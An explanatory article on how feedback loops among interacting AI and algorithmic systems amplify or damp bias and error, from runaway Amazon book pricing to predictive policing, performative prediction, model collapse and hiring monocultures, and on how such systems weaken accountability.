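# Feedback Loops and Weakened Accountability in Multi-Agent AI Systems

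## What are feedback loops and accountability in systems of many AI agents?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents whose outputs affect one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as placing an order or changing a price, rather than only answering questions. Sometimes one company designs the agents to work together. Often the agents interact only because they use the same market or website, and their owners don't know of each other. Such systems raise two problems. The first is feedback loops, in which an agent's output affects other agents and returns to it as input, so that a small mistake grows. The second is weakened accountability, because when something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell whose decision it was and who owes anyone an explanation.

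Both problems appeared, in a harmless form, on Amazon in the spring of 2011, between two programs far simpler than today's AI agents.

### A $24 million book about flies

A postdoctoral researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that had gone out of print. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out the pattern, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Every day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

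Multiplying the two numbers gives the effect of one full round: 1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.2684. Each round raised both prices by almost 27%, so they doubled about every three days. That figure of 1.2684 is the loop's gain, the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a deviation. Above one, the deviation grows; below one, it shrinks. (Strictly, the two rules multiplied the whole price, not its distance from a sensible price, but once a $100 book costs many thousands the difference hardly matters.)

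Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that bordeebook's price was $2,198,177.95 when the lab first looked. Ten rounds of repricing, each multiplying the price by 1.2684, bring it to within a hundred dollars of the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93. The multipliers are therefore consistent with these prices, and the lab seems to have found the listing about ten days before the peak.

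The price at which the climb began is unknown, but on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97. If the climb had also started from about $135, the peak was some 175,600 times the starting price, and reaching it would have taken ln(175,600) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. A starting price ten times higher or lower would change this estimate by fewer than ten rounds. On the same assumption, bordeebook's copy would have cost about $700 after a week and about $170,000 after a month, without anyone stepping in.

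Each rule could make sense on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because charging more than a visible competitor ought to lose every sale. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its much longer record of good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from another seller, so its price had to include a margin. Eisen inferred these motives from outside, but it is hard to imagine why either seller would want a price that no one would pay.

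The prices kept rising because each seller's price depended on the other's. If profnath's price had stayed at $106.23, bordeebook's would have gone to $134.97 and stopped there, and if bordeebook's had stayed fixed, profnath's would have settled just below it. With profnath's rule in place, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% pushed the gain above one.

### Loops, agents and the people behind them

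A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its later input, directly or through other systems. On Amazon, each seller's price affected its competitor's price, which in turn affected the seller's own next price. The sellers were the deployers, meaning the people or organisations that use an AI system for their own purposes. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and may be a different party. Eisen learned, for example, that several companies offered pricing software to Amazon retailers.

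Whether the two programs count as agents is debatable, but the arithmetic of the loop is the same either way. They acted repeatedly without anyone's approval, but each followed one fixed rule. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear.

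An error is a departure from the right answer, and a bias is a systematic departure from some standard, in the same direction each time. The term "bias" means little unless the standard is stated. The standard might be a true rate, equal treatment of two groups, or, on Amazon, the going price of a book. Bordeebook's 27% markup was a bias in this sense, and probably a deliberate one. Amplification is the growth of a bias or error as it passes through successive decisions or agents.

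Many feedback loops shrink deviations instead of amplifying them. A thermostat controls the heating, the heating changes the room temperature, and the temperature is the thermostat's next input, so this is as much a feedback loop as the Amazon pair. Suppose the target is 20 °C, the room is at 16 °C, and each adjustment halves the deviation. The deviation goes from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The gain is one half, and after ten rounds the deviation is a few thousandths of a degree. If someone opens a window, the loop reduces the new deviation in the same way.

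The thermostat has a fixed reference, a target that the loop cannot change. Each pricing program instead based its price only on the other's, and Eisen points out that neither had a built-in sanity check. Used copies were listed on the same page at $35.54, but apparently neither program took them into account. A simple price ceiling would have stopped the climb in its first weeks.

A gain below one can still lead to a bad outcome. If both sellers had followed profnath's rule, the gain would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983 ≈ 0.9966, and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. Damping helps only when the loop settles at a sensible value. Someone also has to measure the gain to know whether a loop will amplify or damp, because a diagram of which system feeds which cannot show this.

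### Who answers for the price?

If a library's automatic ordering system had bought the book, who would have owed the library an explanation? In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

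Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if none follow. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without any formal power to punish. The forum also doesn't have to be the party that gave the actor its task. A court, for example, can call people to account even if it never employed them.

Bovens also holds that transparency is not enough for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In the textbook case, both prices were public to the cent, and an outsider worked out both pricing rules to several digits. The prices fell after somebody noticed them, but nothing in Eisen's account suggests that either seller had to explain anything to anyone.

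Accountability is different from causal responsibility, blame and liability. Causal responsibility concerns only what produced the outcome, and a program can have it. Both pricing programs did, because holding either price constant would have stopped the climb. Blame is a moral judgement on someone who could and should have acted otherwise, and it usually requires some control over events and some chance of foreseeing them. The sellers perhaps deserve a little blame for leaving a price unwatched for weeks. Liability means that the law can make someone compensate for a harm or punish them for it, even if they are not to blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. An actor can also be fully accountable and be judged favourably, and Bovens notes that forums often reach such judgements.

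A pricing program cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense, because no forum can oblige it to justify itself and it has nothing a penalty could take away. Someone else has to answer for it. In the debate over the "responsibility gap", philosophers disagree about whether there is always a person or organisation that can fairly do so.

Finding that person was difficult long before AI agents. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known. He found it inadequate to blame whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole.

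The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Teams and companies write software together, build in parts that other people wrote, and run the result on somebody else's hardware, so a fault may have no single author. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of claiming ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

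Thompson's officials worked for the same government, under superiors who could demand their files, whereas the two booksellers had no common superior or shared purpose. Each bookseller may have known the other only by its listed price. There was no obvious forum to hold them accountable for what they did jointly, except perhaps Amazon, which ran the marketplace.

### Two claims about many agents

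Researchers make two broad claims about interacting AI agents. The amplification claim is that bias and error grow as they pass between systems, beyond what any one system would have produced. This cannot always be true, because a loop with a gain below one shrinks whatever enters it, and an agent may catch another's mistake instead of repeating it. It remains an open question whether bias and error more often grow or shrink in practice, and under what conditions.

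The claim about accountability is that the link between what a deployer intended and what happens weakens as more systems take part and people stop reviewing individual decisions. The textbook case is mixed evidence for this. The outcome was nothing like what the deployers intended, but a biologist with a web browser traced its causes within days. He had to examine only two programs, their rules did not change, and anyone could read their outputs. An investigator would have none of these advantages with thousands of agents that adapt to one another and exchange messages in private.

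Hammond and colleagues make both claims in general terms in a Cooperative AI Foundation report on what can go wrong when advanced agents interact. The report has several dozen contributors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. In a system of many agents, each agent's action changes the environment and the other agents' behaviour, which in turn affects its own next action. Hammond and colleagues note that this feedback loop can dampen changes as well as amplify them.

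They emphasise speed most. Competition favours trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers, which leaves people little time to react, as in the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market. The booksellers' programs completed one round a day, so their owners had perhaps seven weeks to notice. At one round a second, the same price rise would have taken under a minute.

A feedback loop can also include a person. Hammond and colleagues imagine a user with two AI agents, one recommending news articles and the other social media posts. Each agent adjusts to the user's beliefs and shifts them slightly, then adjusts to the shift the other caused. They expect the user's views to harden much faster than with one agent. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer no measurements comparing two agents with one.

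Hammond and colleagues also describe how unfairness can compound without a feedback loop. When a decision is all-or-nothing, perfect fairness is often impossible, so most fairness guarantees allow a small amount of unfairness. Several systems that each meet such a guarantee may still treat the same people unfairly. Suppose that five services each treat one person in a hundred unfairly. If the people affected by each service are independent and random, practically nobody is treated unfairly by all five. If they are the same people each time, one person in a hundred is, yet an audit of any single service would find only the permitted 1%. Hammond and colleagues add that systems designed to decide together could do better than separate ones, because one can make up for what another withheld. They say that how fairness guarantees combine is little understood.

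They briefly discuss what they call accountability diffusion. They argue that responsibility weakens when several systems share a decision, much as it does in human groups, where bystanders are slower to help if others are present. They expect responsibility to be harder to assign with AI, because some outcomes may emerge from the interaction and be difficult or impossible to attribute to any one agent, and they call for ways of dividing credit and blame among systems. They give no experiment in support, and the analogy is imperfect, because a bystander holds back when somebody else might act, whereas it seems that no person was watching on Amazon for most of those seven weeks.

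Hammond and colleagues were also writing largely about the future in 2025. They described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and said that most of the risks in their catalogue had not yet emerged. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. Those who rated multi-agent risks put the chance of a catastrophe from them by 2030 (more than a million deaths, for example, or losses above $100 billion) at more than 5%, even with pragmatic mitigations. The panel's estimates were above 5% for all 24 risks in the study, and multi-agent risks were not among the five it rated most severe.

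## How does one system amplify bias by learning from its own decisions?

It took both booksellers' programs to push up a price, but a single system can form a loop if its decisions determine which data it later learns from. For example, a lender might use software to predict who will repay. The lender approves the applicants with a low predicted risk, waits to see who pays, and retrains the software on the results. Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the results don't show whether refusing them was right.

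Learning only from approved loans makes some mistakes last far longer than others. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. If the software puts a group's risk at 10% when it is really 30%, the lender grants the loans and sees the defaults, and the next version of the software has a better estimate. If the software puts the risk at 30% when it is really 10%, the lender refuses the whole group and gets no repayment data to correct the estimate. An overestimate of risk can therefore last indefinitely without growing. Employers have the same problem because they learn only about the people they hired, as do police forces because they discover crime only where they patrol.

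Selective data is one of several ways a decision can affect a system's later input. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them into five types, based on what the decision changes. All five can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
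|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People who expect a refusal stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | The person's real situation | A refusal makes someone's finances worse | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default likelier | Measurement |
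| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved borrowers' repayments count | Representation |

The last column uses three different standards. Representation bias means the data don't match the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but describe a world shaped by earlier unfair treatment. Measurement bias means a recorded proxy, such as a credit score, is a less accurate measure of the real quality for some groups than for others.

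Loops can also remove bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a service that recommends a video to users from two groups. In one version, the service initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error shrank to about zero as accurate new clicks came in. In another, users left if they got no recommendation and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed, so the less interested group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

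### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the effect of selective data mathematically, using a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the district it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. On average, the officer therefore patrols each district in proportion to its recorded crime. The model also assumes, in the police's favour, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

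Suppose that a day's patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to true crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. The urn starts with ten balls of each colour. In the first 100 days, the officer spends about 50 days in each district and finds about 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B, so B's share of the urn rises from 50% to 50.8%.

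B's share of patrols keeps rising after it reaches 52.4%. At that point B has more patrols as well as more crime per patrol, so it supplies 54.8% of the new records. Whatever the split, the odds that a new record comes from B are 1.1 times the odds that a patrol went there. The split can hold steady only if B gets all of the patrols or none, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with 100% of them.

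That result holds only in the limit, and with rates this close the system takes a very long time to approach it. On the average path, B passes its fair share after about 330 days but takes about 37 years to reach 60%. To reach 90%, A's own record would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold. In the meantime, luck matters much more. Even if the two crime rates are identical, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If each district starts with ten balls, roughly a third of runs settle outside the range from 39% to 61%, and if each starts with one, every split is equally likely. For similar districts, then, the practical danger in this model is that chance differences early on become a lasting part of the record.

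The drift is faster when crime rates are further apart or when the system forgets old records. Both were true of the Oakland simulations. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the first of these in 2016 with PredPol, a commercial program used by the Los Angeles police and other forces. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac gave the program Oakland's historical crime records and compared where it sent police with a synthetic population of likely drug users built from public health data. In the simulation, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use. The simulation did not examine actual policing in Oakland.

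Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same data. The district with the most records had 609 past incidents, 87 times as many as a randomly chosen district with 7, but estimated drug use in the two differed only by a factor of 1.6. The model also exaggerated the difference even between the two districts with the most records. Based on drug use, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

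### Discounting what the police were bound to find

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries, and a larger proportion of them where patrols are more frequent. A discovery in one district enters the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

If A gets 90% of patrols and crime is equally common in both districts, at 10% per patrol, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B over 1,000 days. Keeping a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's leaves nine from each, so the record reflects equal crime. In general, if s is B's share of patrols, B adds records at a rate of s × (B's crime rate) × (1 − s), and A at (1 − s) × (A's crime rate) × s. Both rates contain the factor s(1 − s), so the ratio of new records depends only on crime. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share settles at 52.4%. Survey statisticians use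 the same idea when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

The correction is applied to a program's input data, so a police force could use it without knowing how the program works. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its predictions hovered around the correct split, though with a lot of noise. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely from run to run.

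Residents' crime reports also help, because they come in even from districts where no officer went. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, B's share is 53.6% under the paper's formula, compared with 100% from discoveries alone. This one independent source of data greatly reduces the error, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some remains, and PredPol still looked vulnerable in their simulations that included reports.

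Neither remedy helps if the counts themselves are wrong. If crime is equal but officers record twice as much of it per patrol in B, the corrected system will send two-thirds of patrols to B and keep doing so.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes get recorded but not how many happen. Often, though, a prediction affects the event it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results.

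Suppose that 70% of a group of applicants would default if predictions had no influence, and that every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the real risk. A model that predicts 70% then produces a default rate of 75%. Retrained on that result, it predicts 75%, and the default rate rises to 76.25%. The sequence converges on 76.7%, where the prediction matches the default rate, so retraining changes nothing. This example is a version of the biased coin used by Perdomo and colleagues, who call such a point performatively stable.

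The gain here is one quarter, so the loop damps deviations, but it settles almost seven points above what the risk would be without predictions. An auditor who then compared forecasts with defaults would find that they matched exactly. This stable model doesn't have the smallest error, however. If a second group has a risk of 30% and the effect works symmetrically, squared error is smallest when the model predicts 90% for the riskier group, 80% of whom then default. That forecast is further from the actual default rate, but it makes the outcomes easier to predict.

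Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Three constants matter:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, D(θ) shifts by at most ε times that distance. The shift is an "earth mover's distance", the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
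- β is the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of ℓ with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards as the parameters change. A larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is then less than one. If any of the three requirements fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if a forecast of congestion empties a road and a forecast of clear traffic fills it, each retrained forecast will be the opposite of the last.

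The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats these conditions as standard. They are restrictive because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

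### Models trained on model output

Generative models and image taggers can form a more direct loop, because their output ends up on the web and developers collect it as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photos of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A tagger that always gives the likelier answer labels every woman a nurse, and its labels make the next dataset more skewed. If it instead labels a random two-thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors, it preserves the ratio but is right 56% of the time instead of 67%.

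Taori and Hashimoto set an upper bound on the bias such a loop can produce. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If one round of training adds at most δ to the bias in its data, measured against the human-labelled data, the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. Over time, a share p = k/(m + k) of the data comes from models, so each round carries forward p times the existing bias and adds up to δ more. The total is therefore at most the geometric series δ(1 + p + p² + …), which equals δ(m + k)/m. This sum is finite as long as people keep supplying some of the labels, because p is then below one.

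This conflicts with the common view that bias compounds with each retraining. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, use a toy model in which every retraining multiplies bias by a fixed factor, which they assume is typically above one. If bias grew by 10% a round, it would double in a little over seven rounds. Their model has no term for fresh human data.

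A finite limit on amplification can still allow a lot of bias. In an experiment on images of activities such as cooking, human annotators labeled 70% of the people female, while the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the model's figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the amplification came from the initial training, before any feedback. In another test with pictures of animals, where the initial δ was small, the excess of dogs grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

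Feedback can also destroy variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes "model collapse", in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappear first. If a phrase appears in one in a thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that only reproduces its sample can't bring it back. In late collapse, the output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

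Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model that was small for its time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When they used no original data after the first generation, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that it is unrealistic to assume old data are discarded. They compared training each model only on the previous model's output with training it on all the data accumulated so far. For linear regression, they calculated the error exactly. With T examples per round, d input variables and noise of variance σ², the first model's error is E = σ²d/(T − d − 1). If the data are replaced each round, the error after n rounds is nE. If the data accumulate,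 it is E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds π²E/6, or about 1.64E. The examples from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added, so the contribution of their noise to the squared error shrinks as 1/i².

In their experiments with small language models (9 to 125 million parameters), error on new text also rose when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when synthetic data was added to it. The larger amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulating data helped less with a model that generates faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

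Part of the dispute was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Two research groups looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, but only one called it collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on the assumption that all earlier data is deleted, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat.

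The choice of baseline still matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, even Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating loop performs badly. After ten rounds its error is 1.55E, whereas ten rounds' worth of real data would have reduced it to about a tenth of E.

By 2026, practical advice had largely converged on retaining real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends this and treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls retaining real data the standard mitigation. This is easy with archives that predate generative AI. With newer text, developers have to know which text people wrote, and much of the rest comes from other companies' models.

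### When the average hides the loss

A bound on average error is a poor guide to a model's error on small groups, whose data are often among the rare cases. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran chains of image models in which each generation learned from the previous one's pictures and labels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished from the data. Choosing training batches that represented every combination of group and label reduced the disparities. Like Ensign and colleagues' correction, this counteracts the loop by changing what enters the training data, but it requires knowing each person's group.

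The newest evidence for language models comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on human-written biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had completed from short human-written openings. They tested how well it identified people's professions and measured the gender gap with an index, the squared difference in correct answers for men and women, averaged over 28 professions. The index rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and the errors followed stereotypes about jobs such as nursing.

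Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before the usual warning signs appear, citing the improvement in perplexity over the same five rounds. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which becomes easier to predict as it becomes more uniform. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%, so running that test would have revealed a problem.

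The other runs cast doubt on whether the bias compounds steadily. When each round restarted from the same earlier model instead of continuing with the latest one, the index jumped to 17.51 in the first round, then fluctuated and ended at 17.92. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples and training continued from the latest version, the index peaked at 18.82 and fell back to 13.45. By then the knowledge score was about what guessing would give, so the gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone.

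All of these runs replaced the human biographies with synthetic ones, the arrangement Gerstgrasser and colleagues found most harmful. Keeping the originals might limit the gender gap, just as it limits average error, but these experiments did not test this.

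## What changes when many systems learn from each other's decisions?

A feedback loop that is stable with one system can grow without limit when others join it. Suppose a song would have 100,000 listeners a week without recommendations. A streaming service estimates the song's audience from last week's public chart, and its recommendations add one listener for every five in the estimate. The chart settles at 125,000 listeners, 1.25 times the audience without recommendations, because 100,000 + 0.2 × 125,000 = 125,000.

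If n identical services read the same chart and each adds its own listeners, their combined gain is 0.2n. When this gain is below one, the chart settles at 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2n).

| Services | Combined gain | First three charts | Where the chart settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100,000, 120,000, 124,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 100,000, 180,000, 244,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 | Nowhere: it gains 100,000 every week |
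| 6 | 1.2 | 100,000, 220,000, 364,000 | Nowhere: it grows faster every week |

The fifth service is no different from the other four, and any one of them alone would inflate the chart by only a quarter. Adding services also slows the loop before it breaks. With one service, the chart comes within 1% of its final value in two weeks, while with four it takes twenty weeks.

These results all assume that each new service adds its own influence. If n services instead divide the same listeners among themselves, each has an effect of 0.2/n, so the combined gain stays at 0.2 and the chart settles at 125,000 however many services there are. Adding systems strengthens the feedback only if it raises their total influence on the shared data.

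### When joint retraining settles

The song is a simple case of performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they are about, but with several learners. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, study players who each train a model on data that depend on everyone's models. Mapping apps are an example, because their suggested routes jointly determine the traffic that each app tries to predict. Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

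√( Σ (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)² ) < 1.

As with a single learner, βᵢ and γᵢ describe the smoothness and curvature of player i's loss. The sensitivity εᵢ now measures how far player i's data shift when all the players' models change.

In the song example, with squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1. If all n estimates rise by one listener, the chart rises by 0.2n. The old and new sets of estimates are √n apart, because each of the n estimates changed by one, so ε is 0.2n/√n, or 0.2√n. The square root of the sum of n copies of ε² is 0.2n, the combined gain in the table. When the condition fails, a stable equilibrium may not exist, and with five services there is none.

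In the song example, a higher estimate raises the outcome, but forecasts can also lower the outcome they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts congestion. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses this second case. In its model, all agents predict the same outcome, and agent i's prediction lowers it in proportion to a weight λᵢ, which in a financial market might represent a fund's capital. The sum of the weights, L, is the agents' collective influence. Under mild conditions there is exactly one stable point, and in this model it also gives the lowest total error.

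The danger here is that the agents' corrections can overshoot. In a simplified version, each agent moves its forecast a fraction η of the way towards the latest outcome, so every round multiplies the deviation from the stable point by 1 − η(1 + L). With η = 0.1, deviations shrink as long as L is below 19. When L is above 19, each correction overshoots the stable point by more than the original error.

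Piliouras and Yu's agents use a more elaborate learning rule that keeps a model's weights positive and makes them add up to one, so the weights can't grow without limit. The models can still become chaotic, meaning that infinitely many starting models have paths that keep coming close together and separating again. For any given group of agents, a small enough learning rate leads to the stable point. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, chaos occurs once the agents' collective influence is large enough. The chaos proof covers models with two features and agents that share a learning rate.

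In their simulated example with a learning rate of 0.05, the formula for the dynamics implies that the stable point stops attracting nearby models when the total influence, L, passes about 8.5. If each agent has an influence of 1, at most eight agents can settle there. At L = 14, the simulation is chaotic. Halving the learning rate raises the threshold to about 18. As with the song, adding agents is a problem only if it increases the total influence.

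Most of this theory assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in the data. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* argues that competition usually violates this assumption. It models two lenders that compete on interest rates and credit score thresholds, where a slightly lower rate could win over a rival's borrowers all at once.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop both the assumption and Narang and colleagues' condition, which they note becomes harder to satisfy as more players join. They require only that each player uses a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Their guarantee then holds for any number of players, but it applies to a random mixture of the models used over time, not to the latest one. For example, if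 drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of congestion above 50%, an app that retrains only on yesterday's traffic keeps reversing its forecast. If it retrains on the average of all past days, its forecasts approach 50%. Gradient descent also counts as no-regret if its steps get smaller over time, but Piliouras and Yu's agents use fixed steps.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods prevent runaway loops. But stability can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the five streaming services can't enter an estimate above one million. The chart is always 100,000 above their estimates, so each service would have done better with a higher one, and the estimates climb to the limit. The chart then stands at 1.1 million, eleven times the true audience. This outcome is stable because one million is the best estimate allowed.

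### Loops that no participant can see

In a 2015 paper on maintaining machine learning systems, Sculley and colleagues at Google described "hidden feedback loops", in which two systems influence each other only through their effects on the world. For example, one team's system might choose the products on a web page while another team's system chooses the reviews beside them. A better choice of products changes which reviews people click on, and the review system learns from those clicks. The systems can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's model may change the firm's trades and therefore the prices that a rival's model learns from.

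An owner who tests only its own system can easily miss such a loop. Suppose one of the four streaming services raises its estimate by 10,000 for a week. The chart rises by 2,000, a gain of 0.2, which seems harmless. If the service keeps its estimate raised for months, the other three react to the chart and to each other, and the chart ends up 5,000 above where it started. Dividing the short-term rise by the long-term rise gives 0.4, which is one minus the gain from the other three services. Their gain is therefore 0.6, and adding the first service's 0.2 gives a combined gain of 0.8. A real service would struggle to do this calculation because a song's audience changes for many other reasons over several months.

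Statistical methods for such cases are recent. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) offers ways to quantify uncertainty when several learners affect the data. Its example is a group of banks whose default predictions change who later applies for loans.

Generative models can also form hidden loops, because some of the text they train on comes from other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies these interactions, which are mostly unintentional. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents such interactions as a directed network and finds that whether performance collapses depends critically on which models learn from which. A developer can inspect its own training data but not the data used to train other companies' models.

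### The same rejection ten times

Many systems can also fail the same person without a feedback loop. Suppose ten employers each reject 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model and the same information, the chance is 20%. In both cases, each employer rejects one applicant in five, and the average applicant receives two rejections.

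In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this mathematically in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that sharing an algorithm can reduce overall welfare, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative available to each firm, because the firms then make the same mistakes. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), it captures how far separate systems exclude the same individuals, particularly when the systems share components.

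In 2023, Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. In 11 datasets, they found people whom every available system misclassified. When a system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom some other system already classified correctly.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses four years of data from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play short online games, and a model trained for the position either recommends them or doesn't. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each decision were independent, with the same average chance of rejection, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

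Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. But pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone many times. To test whether applying more widely would help, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Everyone got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to those they had chosen, it took 25 applications to reach a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

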